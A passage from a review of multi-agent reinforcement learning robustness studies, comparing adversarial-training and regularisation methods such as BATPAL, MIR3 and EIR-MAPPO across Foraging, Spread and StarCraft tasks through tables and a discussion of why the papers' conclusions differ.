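| Foraging, level 1 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Foraging, level 4 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Foraging, unseen | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Spread, none | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spread, level 1 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Spread, level 4 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
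| Spread, unseen | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 2s3z, none | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 2s3z, level 1 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| 2s3z, level 4 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 2s3z, unseen | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| MMM, none | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MMM, level 1 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
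| MMM, level 4 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| MMM, unseen | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training did not always help. In Spread, plain MAPPO outscored EIR-MAPPO at all four severity levels, scoring 0.85, 0.70, 0.67 and 0.58 against 0.78, 0.57, 0.62 and 0.49. In the task's own units, the gap at level 4 was about 13 points on a scale from −189 to −47. Plain MAPPO also outscored RAP under all ten attacks in Spread. Across all four tasks, plain MAPPO outscored EIR-MAPPO in 14 of the 40 combinations of task and attack and tied in one.

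On 2s3z, plain MAPPO's win rate fell from 96% without an attack to 0% at attack level 4. BATPAL, the best adversarial training method in this study, still won 70% of games at that level. It beat plain MAPPO in all 40 combinations and was never worse without an attack. The weakest adversarial training method could do worse than plain training.

The severity levels give BATPAL an advantage because their attackers trained alongside it. BATPAL also leads on the three unseen attacks, which avoid this problem. Its average improvement over plain MAPPO ranges from 0.15 in Spread to 0.49 on 2s3z. BATPAL closed 70% of the gap between plain MAPPO and the informed defender in foraging, 78% in Spread, 74% on 2s3z and 93% on MMM.

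The tasks differ in how much one faulty agent matters. In Spread, the remaining agents can still get close to their targets and earn part of the reward. A StarCraft battle is either won or lost, so a moderate loss of strength can turn an almost certain victory into an almost certain defeat. One compromised unit is also a fifth of the team on 2s3z but a tenth on MMM, where plain MAPPO still won 45% of games on average against the unseen attacks.

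Kazari and Dán played 50 episodes for each victim, for a total of 250 on 2s3z. Over 250 episodes, a 70% win rate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points from chance alone. This margin doesn't include differences between separately trained teams, so the smaller gaps in the table are uncertain, though the gap between 0% and 70% is not.

### Why the results differ

The next table sets the main results side by side.

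| Test | Developers who ran it | Attack or fault | Without training perturbations | With training perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft with spare units | MIR3 | New attackers against frozen teams | MIR3 first on all six maps | Four methods, all behind MIR3 |
| Quadrotors | MIR3 | New attackers against frozen teams | MIR3 ahead | EIR-MAPPO strong but behind MIR3 |
| Ten real robots | MIR3 | Attacker from simulation | MIR3 first by 14.29%, MADDPG failed | Better than MADDPG |
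| Spread | BATPAL | Three unseen attacks | Plain MAPPO 0.58 | BATPAL 0.73, EIR-MAPPO 0.49 |
| 2s3z | BATPAL | Three unseen attacks | Plain MAPPO 0.16 | BATPAL 0.65, EIR-MAPPO 0.39 |
| StarCraft with missing units | IBAL | One or two units disabled | Plain QMIX behind IBAL | IBAL first |

(The four competing methods in the first row include ERNIE, which searches for perturbations only in the learning update.)

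In all three papers, the developers' own method ranked first. The results may still be right, but developers usually know best how to tune their own method, and they choose the tasks and competitors. Scores from different papers are not directly comparable because the teams, attackers and training lengths differ.

The papers contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Li and colleagues show that one regularised method, MIR3, can beat several forms of adversarial training. Kazari and Dán, and Lee and colleagues, show that newer forms of adversarial training can beat plain backbones. These results would all still hold if MIR3 were better than M3DDPG and ROM-Q but worse than BATPAL.

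The papers on MIR3 and BATPAL both include EIR-MAPPO, but their results against it are not a reliable way to compare MIR3 with BATPAL. MIR3 beat EIR-MAPPO with quadrotors, and BATPAL beat it in 38 of 40 combinations. Plain MAPPO often beat it too, so beating EIR-MAPPO does not show that a method could compete with BATPAL.

The strength of the attackers also affects the comparison. Li and colleagues trained attackers against each finished team, which is a demanding test for every method. Some of the attackers in Kazari and Dán's table had trained against a different team, so they may have missed weaknesses in the one they faced.

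The two groups also disagree about whether StarCraft teams can win with a compromised member. Li and colleagues had to add spare units, but Kazari and Dán's informed defender won 73% of games at level 4 on 2s3z without any. This may be partly because Li and colleagues used MADDPG and QMIX as backbones in StarCraft, while Kazari and Dán used MAPPO, and partly because Kazari and Dán trained the informed defender for the attack it faced. A new attacker trained against that defender might have brought its win rate close to zero.
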